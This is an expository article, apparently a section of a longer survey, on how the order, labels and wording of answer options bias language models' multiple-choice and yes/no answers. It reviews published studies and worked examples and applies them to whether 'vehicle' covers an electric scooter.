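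Letters have fewer spellings than words, but many models still have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space before it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that reading the answer from the token with the space, instead of the one without, raised accuracy on MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, and changed which model scored highest.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt with no question in it. This often helped with open lists of answers, but on a set of yes/no questions it changed the accuracy of four sizes of GPT-3 by between −5 and +1.5 percentage points. They also tested choosing whichever answer was more probable after the neutral prompt alone, which gives every question the same answer. Two of the models were right 62.2 percent of the time and the other two 37.8 percent. These figures add up to 100, so two models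 must have given "yes" the higher probability before seeing any question and the other two "no", even though all four were versions of GPT-3.

### Why swapping the two options isn't enough

The usual check for position bias is to ask again with the answers swapped: "A. It is not covered. B. It is covered." A model that chooses A both times has given contradictory answers. But the swap changes both the position and the letter of each answer, so the contradiction could come from a bias toward the first option or toward the letter A.

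We can see the problem by extending the S-shaped curve used earlier. Let x be how strongly the case itself favors "covered", p the advantage of coming first and a the advantage of the letter A. Suppose that x = 0.2, as for the scooter before, p = 0.3 and a = 0.4. There are four ways to print the options:

| First line | Second line | Score for "covered" | Probability of "covered" |
|---|---|---|---|
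| A. Covered | B. Not covered | x + p + a = 0.9 | 71% |
| A. Not covered | B. Covered | x − p − a = −0.5 | 38% |
| B. Covered | A. Not covered | x + p − a = 0.1 | 52% |
| B. Not covered | A. Covered | x − p + a = 0.3 | 57% |

The usual check compares the first two rows, whose scores differ by 2(p + a). The difference here is 1.4, which fits any p and a that add up to 0.7. The check can also miss both biases. If p were 0.5 and a were −0.5, they would cancel in both rows, and the model would seem consistent.

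Swapping only the letters gives the third row, which differs from the first by 2a. Moving each line together with its letter gives the fourth, which differs from the first by 2p. The average of the four scores is x.

This calculation assumes that p and a stay the same when the letters are out of order. That may be false, because a list that starts with B is unusual and a model may handle it differently. Symbols such as # and % avoid this problem because they have no alphabetical order, but a model can prefer one of them too.

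Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, ran all three swaps on six models and six benchmarks. One benchmark, Winogrande, tests common sense with two options per question, which makes it the closest in form to a membership question. The table shows how often each swap changed the option that a model chose:

| Model | Letters swapped | Whole lines moved | Texts swapped under fixed letters |
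|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 89% | 4% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B | 96% | 20% | 100% |
| PaLM 2 | 24% | 10% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 30% | 41% |
| Gemini Pro | 15% | 46% | 62% |

The smallest Llama 2 model kept choosing the same line, whatever its letter, while the two larger ones mostly kept choosing the same letter, wherever it was. This difference appears in the other columns but not in the last, where all three models changed their choice practically every time. All three were right less than half the time, so they evidently made little use of the questions. The commercial models did better, but the ordinary swap still changed more than a third of their answers.

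### The dispute over letters and positions

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on three benchmarks. They found that all kinds of models favored some options over others, and they attributed this to the letters labeling the options. A Llama model with 30 billion parameters got 53 percent of the MMLU questions right in their original form, 68 percent when the correct answer was always A, and 41 percent when it was always D.

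To separate the effect of letters from that of positions, Zheng and colleagues measured how unevenly a model performed across the letters. For each letter, they calculated recall, the share of questions with that correct letter that the model got right, and then took the standard deviation of the recalls. A model with no preference would score close to zero. GPT-3.5 scored 5.5 on MMLU, and shuffling the letters lowered this only to 5.1. If the bias came from position, shuffling should have spread the effect over all the letters and lowered the score further. When the researchers removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the score fell to 1.0.

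Removing the letters also reduced the bias of most other models. But the bias remained pronounced in the 30-billion-parameter Llama, and on two benchmarks it rose slightly in the two larger Llama 2 models, perhaps because position bias and label bias had been partly cancelling each other out. Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias was the main cause and that position bias was real but irregular. They also developed PriDe, which corrects for bias by estimating a model's prior preference for each letter.

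The removal test is weak because it changes more than the label. Without letters, Zheng and colleagues had to score the open models' answers differently, by comparing the probabilities of the full option texts. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) later found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that the scoring method affects the measured bias, and that choosing by letter produces the most bias. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the new scoring method.

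Alzahrani and colleagues also repeated the shuffling test on 11 models. The bias rose in some and fell in others, by such different amounts that they considered the test inconclusive. They then replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, such as a section sign and a Cyrillic letter, and shuffled either the symbols or the texts. The models remained biased, but the size of the bias changed unpredictably, and the researchers could not tell how much came from position and how much from labels. The unfamiliar labels weren't neutral either, since they lowered every model's accuracy on MMLU and made most of the models more biased.

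Wei and colleagues' results seem to contradict Zheng's more directly. For PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, moving whole lines changed more answers than swapping letters in 17 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark. But Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, including changes that cancel out. Moving the lines could change many answers without favoring any position overall, which would barely affect Zheng's measure.

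Neither cause seems likely to be the main one in general, because models in the same family can differ as much as the Llama 2 models do on Winogrande. Further training can also change which option a model prefers. Alzahrani and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 2 7B got 66 percent of the MMLU questions right when the correct answer was always A and 30 percent when it was always B, while the chat version got 31 and 69 percent.

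### Similarity judgments without a right answer

The experiments so far used questions with correct answers. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, studied similarity judgments. These are closer to membership questions because, on Hampton's account, whether a scooter counts as a vehicle depends on how similar it is to the prototypical vehicle.

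They gave GPT-4, in its version of June 2023, three sets of five items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two sets was closer to the first. They put each trio of sets to the model in 32 versions, covering every combination of five choices:

- letters (A, B, C) or symbols (#, %, *) as labels
- the order of the last two labels
- the order of the last two sets
- "closer" or "farther" in the question
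- a request for an explanation or for an answer alone

The 180 trios, from six categories, made 5,760 prompts, and GPT-4 gave usable answers to 5,447. Since every set appeared equally often in each position and under each label, an unbiased model would have chosen the first option half the time and B over C half the time.

| Versions | First option chosen | B chosen over C |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 74% |
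| With letters | 54% | 74% |
| With symbols | 73% | n/a |
| "Closer" | 70% | 80% |
| "Farther" | 56% | 69% |
| Answer alone | 68% | 79% |
| With explanation | 58% | 70% |

The form most people would write, with the labels in alphabetical order and the word "closer", was the worst. With this form, GPT-4 chose B, which was also the first option, 92 percent of the time.

Fixing one bias at a time is risky because it can strengthen another. The symbols largely removed the label bias, with GPT-4 choosing % over * only 54 percent of the time. But the share of first options rose from 54 to 73 percent. Brucks and Toubia suggest that the model relies more on order when the labels offer a weaker cue. The value of p in the calculation above can therefore change with the labels, even for the same model.

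The preference for B calls for some caution because the model was comparing the other sets with one labeled A. Brucks and Toubia note that B is nearer to A in the alphabet than the other label is, which might make set B seem closer. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 also favored B, though less strongly, when asked which set was farther. A membership question with only A and B as labels might produce a different result.

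Llama 3.1 chose the first option 58 percent of the time and chose the option labeled B over the one labeled C 77 percent of the time. Using symbols as labels didn't reduce this label bias, since it also chose % over * 77 percent of the time. GPT-3 had less position bias than the newer GPT-4.

In a second experiment, Brucks and Toubia used single words instead of sets and told GPT-4 that they had randomized the order and the labels. This statement made almost no difference. GPT-4 chose the first option 64 percent of the time with it and 65 percent when they said they had chosen the order and labels deliberately. Either statement led Llama 3.1 to favor the second option instead. Zheng and colleagues had also told GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order, and its score for uneven recall rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1.

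Brucks and Toubia got much better results by taking the majority answer over all 32 versions for each trio from the first experiment. They had drawn the sets at random, so the one they called Set 2 should have won about half of the time. In some single versions it won every time, but with the majority answers it won 50.01 percent of the time for GPT-4 and 50.06 percent for Llama 3.1.

The design makes this result almost inevitable, because any steady preference for a position or label favors Set 3 in as many versions as it favors Set 2. Brucks and Toubia acknowledge that a coin toss would also come out near 50 percent, so they also checked whether averaging improved accuracy. They compared the model's judgments of single words with estimates from Word2Vec, an older system that measures how similar words are by the contexts in which they appear, and found that averaging made the judgments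 more accurate.

For a single borderline case, the split between the versions may be more useful than the majority answer. If a model always chooses the first option, it will answer "covered" in half of the versions and "not covered" in the other half. The tie indicates that its answers contain no information about the scooter, whereas any one version would have given a definite verdict.

### Uncertainty makes the form matter more

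Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, tested whether the order of the options matters more when a model has less information. They took 7,609 questions in Italian and gave five models two possible answers to each, in both orders. In the easiest condition, the prompt included a passage containing the correct answer. In the next, they removed the passage. In the hardest, they also replaced both answers with irrelevant ones and arbitrarily counted one as correct. They ran the same kind of test on pairs of answers to open questions, where people had rated the answers for quality, and on pairs of arguments from a Reddit forum where users try to change each other's minds.

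The table shows each model's accuracy when the correct or better answer came first, minus its accuracy when that answer came second, in percentage points. A positive figure means the model leaned toward the first option.

| Model | Passage given | No passage | Irrelevant answers | Rated answers | Reddit arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9 | +37 | +54 | +47 | −35 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1 | +3 | −18 | +17 | −52 |
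| Gemini 1.5 | +2 | +15 | +35 | +30 | −49 |
| Gemini 2 | +2 | −7 | −27 | −5 | −30 |
| Phi-4 14B | +1 | −12 | +42 | +28 | −64 |

With the passage, option order hardly affected any model except Llama. Without a sensible answer to choose, every model noticeably favored one option or the other. Some of the figures are rough because all the models except Gemma often failed to reply with A or B in the harder conditions, which lowered their accuracy. But the effect of order also grew for Gemma, which almost always gave a proper reply. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern across the 57 subjects of MMLU, where the stronger models changed their answers more often in subjects that were harder for them.

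Labruna and colleagues call the growth exponential, but three conditions with no numerical scale of uncertainty aren't enough to establish the shape of a curve. They also swapped the options' texts but kept the labels in place, so their results combine position bias with label bias.

Part of the growth would occur even if the bias stayed the same size, because a fixed shift changes borderline answers more than clear ones. But a constant bias can't explain why Gemma leaned slightly toward the first option when it had the passage and toward the second when both answers were irrelevant. Phi-4's bias changed direction twice. Uncertainty seems to change the bias itself as well as how much it affects the answers.

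The Reddit results suggest that the kind of text matters too. All five models strongly favored the second argument, including the three that had strongly favored the first of two rated answers. Labruna and colleagues speculate that the models learned this preference from online discussions in which a stronger argument tends to follow a weaker one. As with "yes" and "no", a model's preference on one kind of question doesn't reliably predict its preference on another.

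These findings also limit what we can conclude from current models' good scores on standard benchmarks. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, tested four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 3, with every order of the options. Position bias was statistically detectable only where a model's basic accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95 percent. The strongest models score above that range on standard MMLU, so Tamba argues that finding no bias there means it is not measurable, rather than absent.

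## Separating the answer word, the position, the label and the verdict

In the question "Is an electric scooter a vehicle, yes or no?", the word "yes" expresses the affirmative verdict and is also the first option. Reversing the options to "no or yes" changes only their positions.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates the three by putting the same decision to a model in many forms. The decisions are all moral dilemmas, such as whether to assist in a suicide, rather than judgments about whether a term covers a case. The method can be applied to membership questions, but the biases may be quite different in size there.

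Huang re-examines a finding from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compared models with people. In the second study, with 490 participants, the wording of a question influenced the models' decisions even when the physical action stayed the same. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whereas people did not. Cheung and colleagues also found that models endorsed inaction over action more strongly than people did. This preference concerns the dilemma itself, so a test of yes-bias has to separate it from any preference for an answer word.

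In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes in question format as small as renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about how models make such judgments could not be upheld.

### Flip pairs

A flip pair is two questions that pose the same decision and differ in one feature of form. For the scooter, the two questions could be "Does 'vehicle' cover an electric scooter?" and "Does an electric scooter fall outside the term 'vehicle'?" Let p₊ be the probability that the model judges the scooter covered when "yes" means covered, and p₋ the probability that it judges the scooter covered when "no" means covered. Huang combines them in two ways:

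z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The first, z, estimates the model's reading on a scale from −1 (never covered) to +1 (always covered). The second, b, estimates its bias toward "yes", and negative values mean a bias toward "no".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p₊ is 0.8 and p₋ is 0.3. Then z = 0.1 and b = 0.5. The model leans slightly toward counting the scooter as a vehicle, but the form of the question affects its answer much more than the scooter does. Someone who asked only the first question would report 80 percent in favor, and someone who asked only the second would report 30 percent.

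This b is the bias score used earlier for yes/no answers. The invented model answers "yes" to 80 percent of the first questions and 70 percent of the second, or 75 percent overall, so b is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

Reporting both z and b is important because z alone can't distinguish a biased model from an undecided one. A model that always answers "yes" has p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0, which gives z = 0 and b = 1, and its answers are no evidence of the model's reading. A model that has no bias and is evenly divided about the scooter also has z = 0, but its b = 0 shows that the tie is real.

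The value of b still combines the pull of the word with the pull of its position. To separate them, we ask both questions again with "no" before "yes". If w is the pull toward the word "yes" and f is the pull toward the first option, then

b with "yes" first = w + f

b with "no" first = w − f

If b is 0.5 with "yes" first and 0.1 with "no" first (again, invented numbers), the word part is (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3 and the position part is (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.2. This assumes that the two parts add together and that the position part is the same size in both orders.

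A flip pair also requires the two questions to be opposites. Huang flips the dilemmas by changing the word "approve" to "oppose". But someone who neither approves nor opposes an action would truthfully answer "no" to both questions, which looks the same as a pull toward "no".

Huang's results make neutrality an unlikely explanation for the largest pulls toward "no", though it could still account for some answers. When models answered in their own words, they nearly always chose a course of action. The pull toward "no" also shrank when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no". GPT-5.4 mini, without reasoning, was close to evenly divided on 17 of 18 dilemmas but showed almost no pull toward "no". "Covers" and "falls outside" are closer to true opposites, but an undecided case raises the same problem.

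### Replacing the words with neutral labels

The word part combines a preference for the word "yes" with verdict attachment, the preference for affirming what a question proposes. Because "yes" affirms the proposal in both scooter questions, counterbalancing the order of "yes" and "no" can't separate the two preferences.

To isolate verdict attachment, Huang has the model reply with a neutral label, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. The eight versions of the prompt cover every combination of the question's polarity, which letter means yes, and which letter comes first. The table below applies this to the scooter, using invented probabilities that the model chooses the letter for yes.

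| Instruction | "Does 'vehicle' cover it?" | "Does it fall outside 'vehicle'?" |
|---|---|---|
| A for yes, B for no | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B for no, A for yes | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| B for yes, A for no | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| A for no, B for yes | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Without bias, the average over all eight cells would be 0.50, because a model that affirms one question should deny the other. The actual average is 0.70. Verdict attachment is the share of affirmative answers minus the share of negative ones, or 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40.

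The other quantities are differences between averages:

- Label: the model affirms at 0.80 when A means yes and at 0.60 when B does, so the pull toward A is 0.2.
- Position: it affirms at 0.75 when the letter for yes comes first and at 0.65 when it comes second, so the pull toward the first option is 0.1.
- Reading: it affirms at 0.75 in the left column and at 0.65 in the right, so z is 0.1.

The instruction still contains the words "yes" and "no", even though the model doesn't have to produce them. Huang's measure of verdict attachment could therefore include some bias toward the word "yes" in the instruction.

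### What the ten models did

Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google between June and August 2026, several of them with different amounts of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations. The 20 dilemmas come from Cheung and colleagues' materials, with one rewritten. Most of the main results use only 18 of them because some models refused to answer the two about a vet. Across all forms and repetitions, there were 1.35 million trials, each a new request with no earlier conversation.

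The table shows the ten models, all run without reasoning except the two Gemini models, which Huang ran only with a high reasoning setting. A positive number means a pull toward "yes" in the first two columns of figures and toward the first option in the position column. The last two columns come from the questions with letters.

| Model | b with "yes" first | Word part | Position part | Verdict attachment | Pull toward A |
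|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 | −0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 | −0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
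| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

A b of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 answered "yes" about 5 percent of the time, on pairs of questions where a consistent model would answer "yes" half the time. The size of this bias is somewhat uncertain, because 19 percent of the model's replies to these questions weren't a usable "yes" or "no", and Huang calculated the pulls only from complete sets of answers. But the missing replies can't plausibly explain a bias this large.

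Haiku 4.5 answered "yes" about 13 percent of the time when "yes" came first and about 46 percent when "no" came first. It had two large biases, one toward the word "no" and one toward the last option. In the usual order, "yes or no", both biases favored "no". In the reverse order they nearly canceled, so a test that used only that order would have found almost no bias.

The first four models in the table lean toward "no", as most of the models did in Cheung and colleagues' study. For these four, the lean comes from the word and its position. When they answered with letters instead of words, they affirmed and denied about equally often, so they don't seem to have a general bias against affirming. This doesn't settle what caused Cheung and colleagues' result, since Huang tested different models.

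Results with other labels support the idea that the word itself matters. Huang used thirteen pairs of labels, from numerals to words for "yes" and "no" in several languages. Sonnet 4.6 had little preference between 1 and 2 (−0.05) but clearly favored "I do not" over "I do" (−0.39), even though each label stood for each verdict equally often. In general, the preference was stronger when the labels were more like real yes/no words.

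But changing the labels can also change the other biases. Sonnet 5 had almost no position bias when it answered "yes" or "no" (−0.04), but it favored the last option when it answered with letters (−0.22). In Brucks and Toubia's results, GPT-4's position bias also depended on the labels.

Each comparison rests on at most 18 dilemmas, so the smaller figures in the table are uncertain. Huang's simulation suggests that the 95 percent intervals contain the true value only about 90 percent of the time on average. After a stricter statistical correction, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one bias distinguishable from zero. The exceptions were the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, whose largest biases were below 0.06.

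### A bias that the ordinary test misses

GPT-5.6 Luna looks almost unbiased in an ordinary flip test, with a b of −0.08. But when it answered with letters, it chose the letter for yes about 71 percent of the time, which gives a verdict attachment of +0.42 (95 percent interval about 0.27 to 0.58). Huang found the same tendency with numerals (+0.38), plus and minus signs (+0.39), the Chinese words for "yes" and "no" (+0.36), and "I do" and "I do not" (+0.20), so the tendency isn't specific to the letters A and B.

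Huang describes this as a bias that the ordinary test conceals. But "yes" is also the affirmative answer in an ordinary question, so if the pulls simply add up, Luna must have an opposing pull of about −0.45 toward the word "no". The other labels show no sign of such a pull. Luna favored "I do" over "I do not" by 0.29 and had almost no preference between the two Chinese words.

Alternatively, translating a verdict into a code may make Luna more likely to affirm. Verdict attachment would then be a real bias in questions with coded answers, but it wouldn't be present in every yes/no question. These measurements can't distinguish between the two explanations, though the second seems to fit the other labels better.

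The size of Luna's bias also depends on how the question is flipped. Huang repeated the tests on three models, replacing the approve/oppose pair with two full questions about complementary actions, in the style of Cheung and colleagues. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters and from +0.38 to +0.07 with numerals, and neither new value was distinguishable from zero. But its b in the ordinary yes/no format went from −0.08 to −0.35, so the test that had looked unbiased now showed a bias.

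For the other two models, the pull toward "no" became stronger, from −0.40 to −0.58 in Haiku 4.5 and from −0.70 to −0.85 in Sonnet 4.5. This is probably the most important qualification for using the method on membership questions, because differently worded opposites could give quite different estimates of the same bias. "Does a scooter fall outside the term 'vehicle'?" and "Is a scooter something other than a vehicle?" seem equally good opposites of the original question, so it is worth testing more than one.

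### Why a pull vanishes on clear cases

Averages over a set of questions don't show whether a model resists the effects of a question's form or was asked easy questions. To separate these possibilities, Huang estimates how strongly each model favors one course of action without asking it for a binary answer. The model rates how acceptable the action and its alternative are, for example from 0 to 10. Huang averages the ratings over 24 versions to get θ, which runs from −1 to +1.

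For a membership question, one could ask how well "vehicle" and "not a vehicle" each describe an electric scooter. The ratings also depend on the question's form, typically varying by 0.10 to 0.21 between versions on this two-point-wide scale. In the median configuration, about 90 percent of that variation came from the wording and layout and 10 percent from random differences between repeated answers, so asking the same version more often would have removed very little of it.

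Huang then fits the answers to each flip pair with the formula

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ) is the S-shaped curve used earlier. The plus sign gives p₊ and the minus sign gives p₋. The offset m is how far the form of the question moves the model, in the same units as θ. The parameter s describes how sharply the model's answers change with θ. When s is small, even a slight preference produces nearly the same answer every time.

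Suppose that m and s are both 0.2 for an invented model. As in the earlier example of the car and the scooter, the same shift matters far more for the borderline case:

| Case | θ | p₊ | p₋ | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric scooter | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Bicycle | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Car | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

When m is small compared with s, b is approximately 2(m/s) × p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "covered" without the offset. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a balanced case (p = 0.5) and about 0.01 for a very clear one (p = 0.99), the same offset has about 25 times as much effect on the balanced case.

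This means that a b near zero can have several causes. Huang finds three different ones among the models:

- GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was near a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, where a bias would have been easy to see. Its fitted word offset was only −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09.
- Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three dilemmas. Its average word pull was −0.06, but the fit implies a pull of about −0.53 on a perfectly balanced dilemma.
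- Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive (s = 0.03) that the data say little about how it would respond to a true tie.

The Gemini estimate is very rough, because it comes from a curve fitted to only three dilemmas and its interval extends to zero. Huang calls GPT-5.4 mini genuinely robust, but this is true only of plain yes/no questions. The same configuration had a verdict attachment of +0.22 with letters and favored "I do not" over "I do" by 0.55.

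If m and s describe the model rather than the particular dilemmas, they should predict its biases on new dilemmas. Huang tested this with Haiku 4.5 on ten new dilemmas, fixing the predictions before decoding the binary answers. The predicted word pull was −0.44 and the observed pull was −0.49. For position, the predicted value was −0.37 and the observed value was −0.32.

The averages were close, but the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor. Their correlation with the observed biases was 0.20 for the answer word and 0.39 for position. For position, assuming the old average of −0.33 for every dilemma would have been more accurate than using the fit. The formula explains well why biases are largest near a tie, but it isn't precise enough to correct a model's answer in an individual case.

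Both s and the temperature affect how variable the answers are, but s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 even though all the trials used a temperature of 1. Huang also examined two openly released models whose probabilities are accessible, Qwen3.6 35B and Nemotron 3 Nano 30B. Their sampled answers matched a temperature of about 1, while s was between 0.27 and 0.30 and roughly halved when the models reasoned. Decisiveness therefore seems to depend on how a model turns its preference into a verdict, before any random sampling.

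### Reasoning removes some pulls and leaves others

The next table compares six models with no reasoning and with the most reasoning Huang tested. For Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the maximum tested was a budget of 8,000 tokens, but they typically used around 500 to 650.

| Model | b with "yes" first | Word part | Position part | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 → −0.22 | −0.70 → −0.15 | −0.21 → −0.07 | +0.04 → −0.09 |
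| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 → −0.42 | −0.40 → −0.28 | −0.33 → −0.15 | +0.04 → −0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 → −0.04 | −0.23 → −0.06 | −0.09 → +0.02 | +0.05 → −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 → −0.18 | −0.15 → −0.16 | −0.13 → −0.02 | −0.01 → −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 → +0.11 | +0.01 → +0.10 | +0.01 → +0.01 | +0.22 → +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 → −0.09 | −0.03 → −0.02 | −0.05 → −0.08 | +0.42 → +0.23 |

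Reasoning greatly reduced the largest biases, which is more encouraging than Song and colleagues' finding that step-by-step reasoning usually increased the lean toward "no" in models from 2024 or earlier. In Sonnet 4.6, reasoning almost eliminated the position bias, but the pull toward the word "no" remained. In GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning reduced verdict attachment but introduced a pull toward "yes", which was larger with a little reasoning (+0.18) than with a lot (+0.10).

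With reasoning, Luna's verdict attachment fell by almost half but its b hardly changed, so someone who ran only the ordinary flip test would conclude that reasoning had no effect on this model.

The Sonnet 4.6 comparison has two weaknesses. With maximum reasoning, the strict rule for recognizing answers rejected 35 percent of replies to the yes/no questions, nearly always because the model had bolded the answer word and put a period after it. When Huang counted almost all of these replies, the word pull was smaller, at −0.11, but still didn't differ clearly from the result without reasoning. Huang also collected the maximum-reasoning answers about two weeks later than the others.

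The delay matters because a hosted model can change while its name stays the same. In a separate check on Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning, a measure of its order effect shrank from −0.18 in June to −0.09 in August, while b stayed at −0.27. The check used only 11 matched groups of prompts, so the size of the change is uncertain. Still, reports of a measured bias should give the date as well as the model name.

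Asking for reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model does any. On the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5 percent of calls, and Sonnet 5 produced none in 99.1 percent. In one configuration, Sonnet 4.6 had the same 8,000-token budget as Sonnet 4.5 but typically used seven tokens. Researchers who compare "reasoning on" with "reasoning off" without checking how much a model reasoned may therefore be comparing two nearly identical conditions.

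### Letting the model answer in its own words

If the answer code causes the bias, one remedy is to let the model answer without a code. Huang also asked the models to say in their own words what they would do, and told them not to answer with yes, no or a letter. Two other models, one Claude and one GPT, then read each reply and recorded which course of action the model had chosen, if any.

This covered 21 of the 23 configurations and 23,035 replies. Both judges recorded a definite choice for 97.5 percent of the replies. They agreed on 99.3 percent of the replies that both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the reply had made a choice.

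Huang checked the judges for their own biases by reordering the options and giving the options neutral labels. With these changes, the judges switched a few replies between "made a choice" and "made no choice", but none from one course of action to the other. Deciding what a clear reply says is evidently much easier than deciding what to do in a dilemma.

Across the dilemmas, the judges' recorded choices agreed fairly well with both the ratings and the estimates of z from the balanced yes/no questions, with a median correlation of 0.87 in each case. However, a correlation only shows that the methods rank the dilemmas similarly. It would stay the same if free-text answers leaned toward one course of action by the same amount in every dilemma.

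Huang found almost no undecided replies, but this probably won't carry over to membership questions. The prompts pressed for a choice, and one told the model that it had to decide. That is reasonable in a dilemma, where the person has to do something. But when the question is whether a term covers an electric scooter, "the term leaves this open" may be the most accurate answer. The judges were also least reliable at telling whether a model had made a choice, which accounted for nearly all their disagreements with Huang's own classification of 120 replies. Huang deliberately included many difficult replies, and agreed with the Claude judge on 88 percent of those it scored and with the GPT judge on 78 percent.

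## What experiments on real terms found

Huang's method separates the biases, but it was applied to moral dilemmas, which contain no disputed term. Most experiments on disputed terms come from legal scholars who wanted to know whether a language model could replace a survey of ordinary speakers, so they compared the model's answers with people's and seldom reversed the question. Their results still provide some evidence about answer bias, although we have to work out part of it from the published tables.

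### A survey about "vehicle" as a benchmark

Hart's example was a natural place to start because good data on it already existed. For *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), Kevin Tobia asked 2,835 people recruited online whether objects such as trucks, canoes and crutches were vehicles. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (2024), Engel and McAdams asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model then available through ChatGPT, about 25 of the same objects.

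In Tobia's survey, 97 percent of respondents said that a truck was a vehicle, 51 percent said that a wheelchair was, and 5.5 percent said that crutches were. These figures are less precise than the size of the survey suggests. Every percentage that Engel and McAdams reproduce is a multiple of 1/73, so 73 people seem to have judged each object, which gives the wheelchair figure a standard error of about 6 percentage points. When asked about "vehicle" itself, 7 percent said that it was not a vehicle, so a few percent of the answers at either end of the scale are probably careless.

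Engel and McAdams asked GPT-3.5 whether each object was a vehicle and told it to reply only "Yes" or "No". They collected 100 usable replies per object at a temperature of 1, and used the share of "yes" replies as an estimate of the share of people who would agree. They chose GPT-3.5 over the more accurate GPT-4 because they worried that the newer model would suppress minority answers, and they wanted to detect splits as close as 51 to 49.

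| Object | People who said "yes" | GPT-3.5 replies of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 97% | 100% |
| Bicycle | 67% | 100% |
| Second World War truck | 66% | 100% |
| Wheelchair | 51% | over 85% |
| Toy car | 30% | over 85% |
| Drone | 19% | over 85% |
| Zip line | 10% | 0% |
| Crutches | 5% | 0% |

The model gave the same answer all 100 times for 14 of the 25 objects. It always counted 11 of them as vehicles and never counted the other three. Decisiveness rather than bias explains part of this mismatch. A model that gives the same answer nearly every time even when its preference is modest, as models with a small *s* do in Huang's formula, will turn 67 percent into 100 and 10 percent into 0. But decisiveness can't turn 19 percent into more than 85, and on drones and toy cars the model gave the opposite answer to most people.

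Yes-bias could explain this, but so could a literal reading of "vehicle". When Engel and McAdams had the model define the term, it typically described a machine for transporting people or goods, and one of its definitions explicitly included travel by air. A drone that delivers parcels fits that description. A reversed question would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but none of the four prompts they compared with the survey included one. The unanimous "no" on crutches doesn't rule out yes-bias, since crutches are clearly not vehicles.

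The definitions came from the second of the four prompts, which asked for a definition before the classification. Asking for the definition first made the fit worse, and the model now called 12 objects vehicles every time. The third prompt described the survey and asked what percentage of participants had said "yes", which didn't help much. The fourth replaced the percentage with seven verbal options from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all" and brought the model's answers much closer to people's.

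The fourth prompt doesn't require a "yes" or "no", but neither does the percentage prompt, so that can't be the whole reason the fourth one worked. Engel and McAdams found the fourth prompt by trying four prompts on a single word, so it might do worse on "landscaping". It also asks for a prediction about other people, which may differ from the model's own verdict on the object.

Engel and McAdams measured fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, and got p = 0.0054 for the direct question and p = 0.0018 for the prompt with a definition. Values this low mean that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. But the test ignores which object each percentage belongs to. A model could reproduce all 25 of the survey's percentages but attach them to the wrong objects, with crutches at 97 percent and trucks at 5.5, and the test would still show a perfect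 fit.

Even apart from this, a high p-value would be weak evidence of a good fit, because the test can miss a real difference. With 25 percentages on each side, for example, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test reaches the usual 5 percent threshold only if the two cumulative distributions differ by at least 40 percentage points somewhere.

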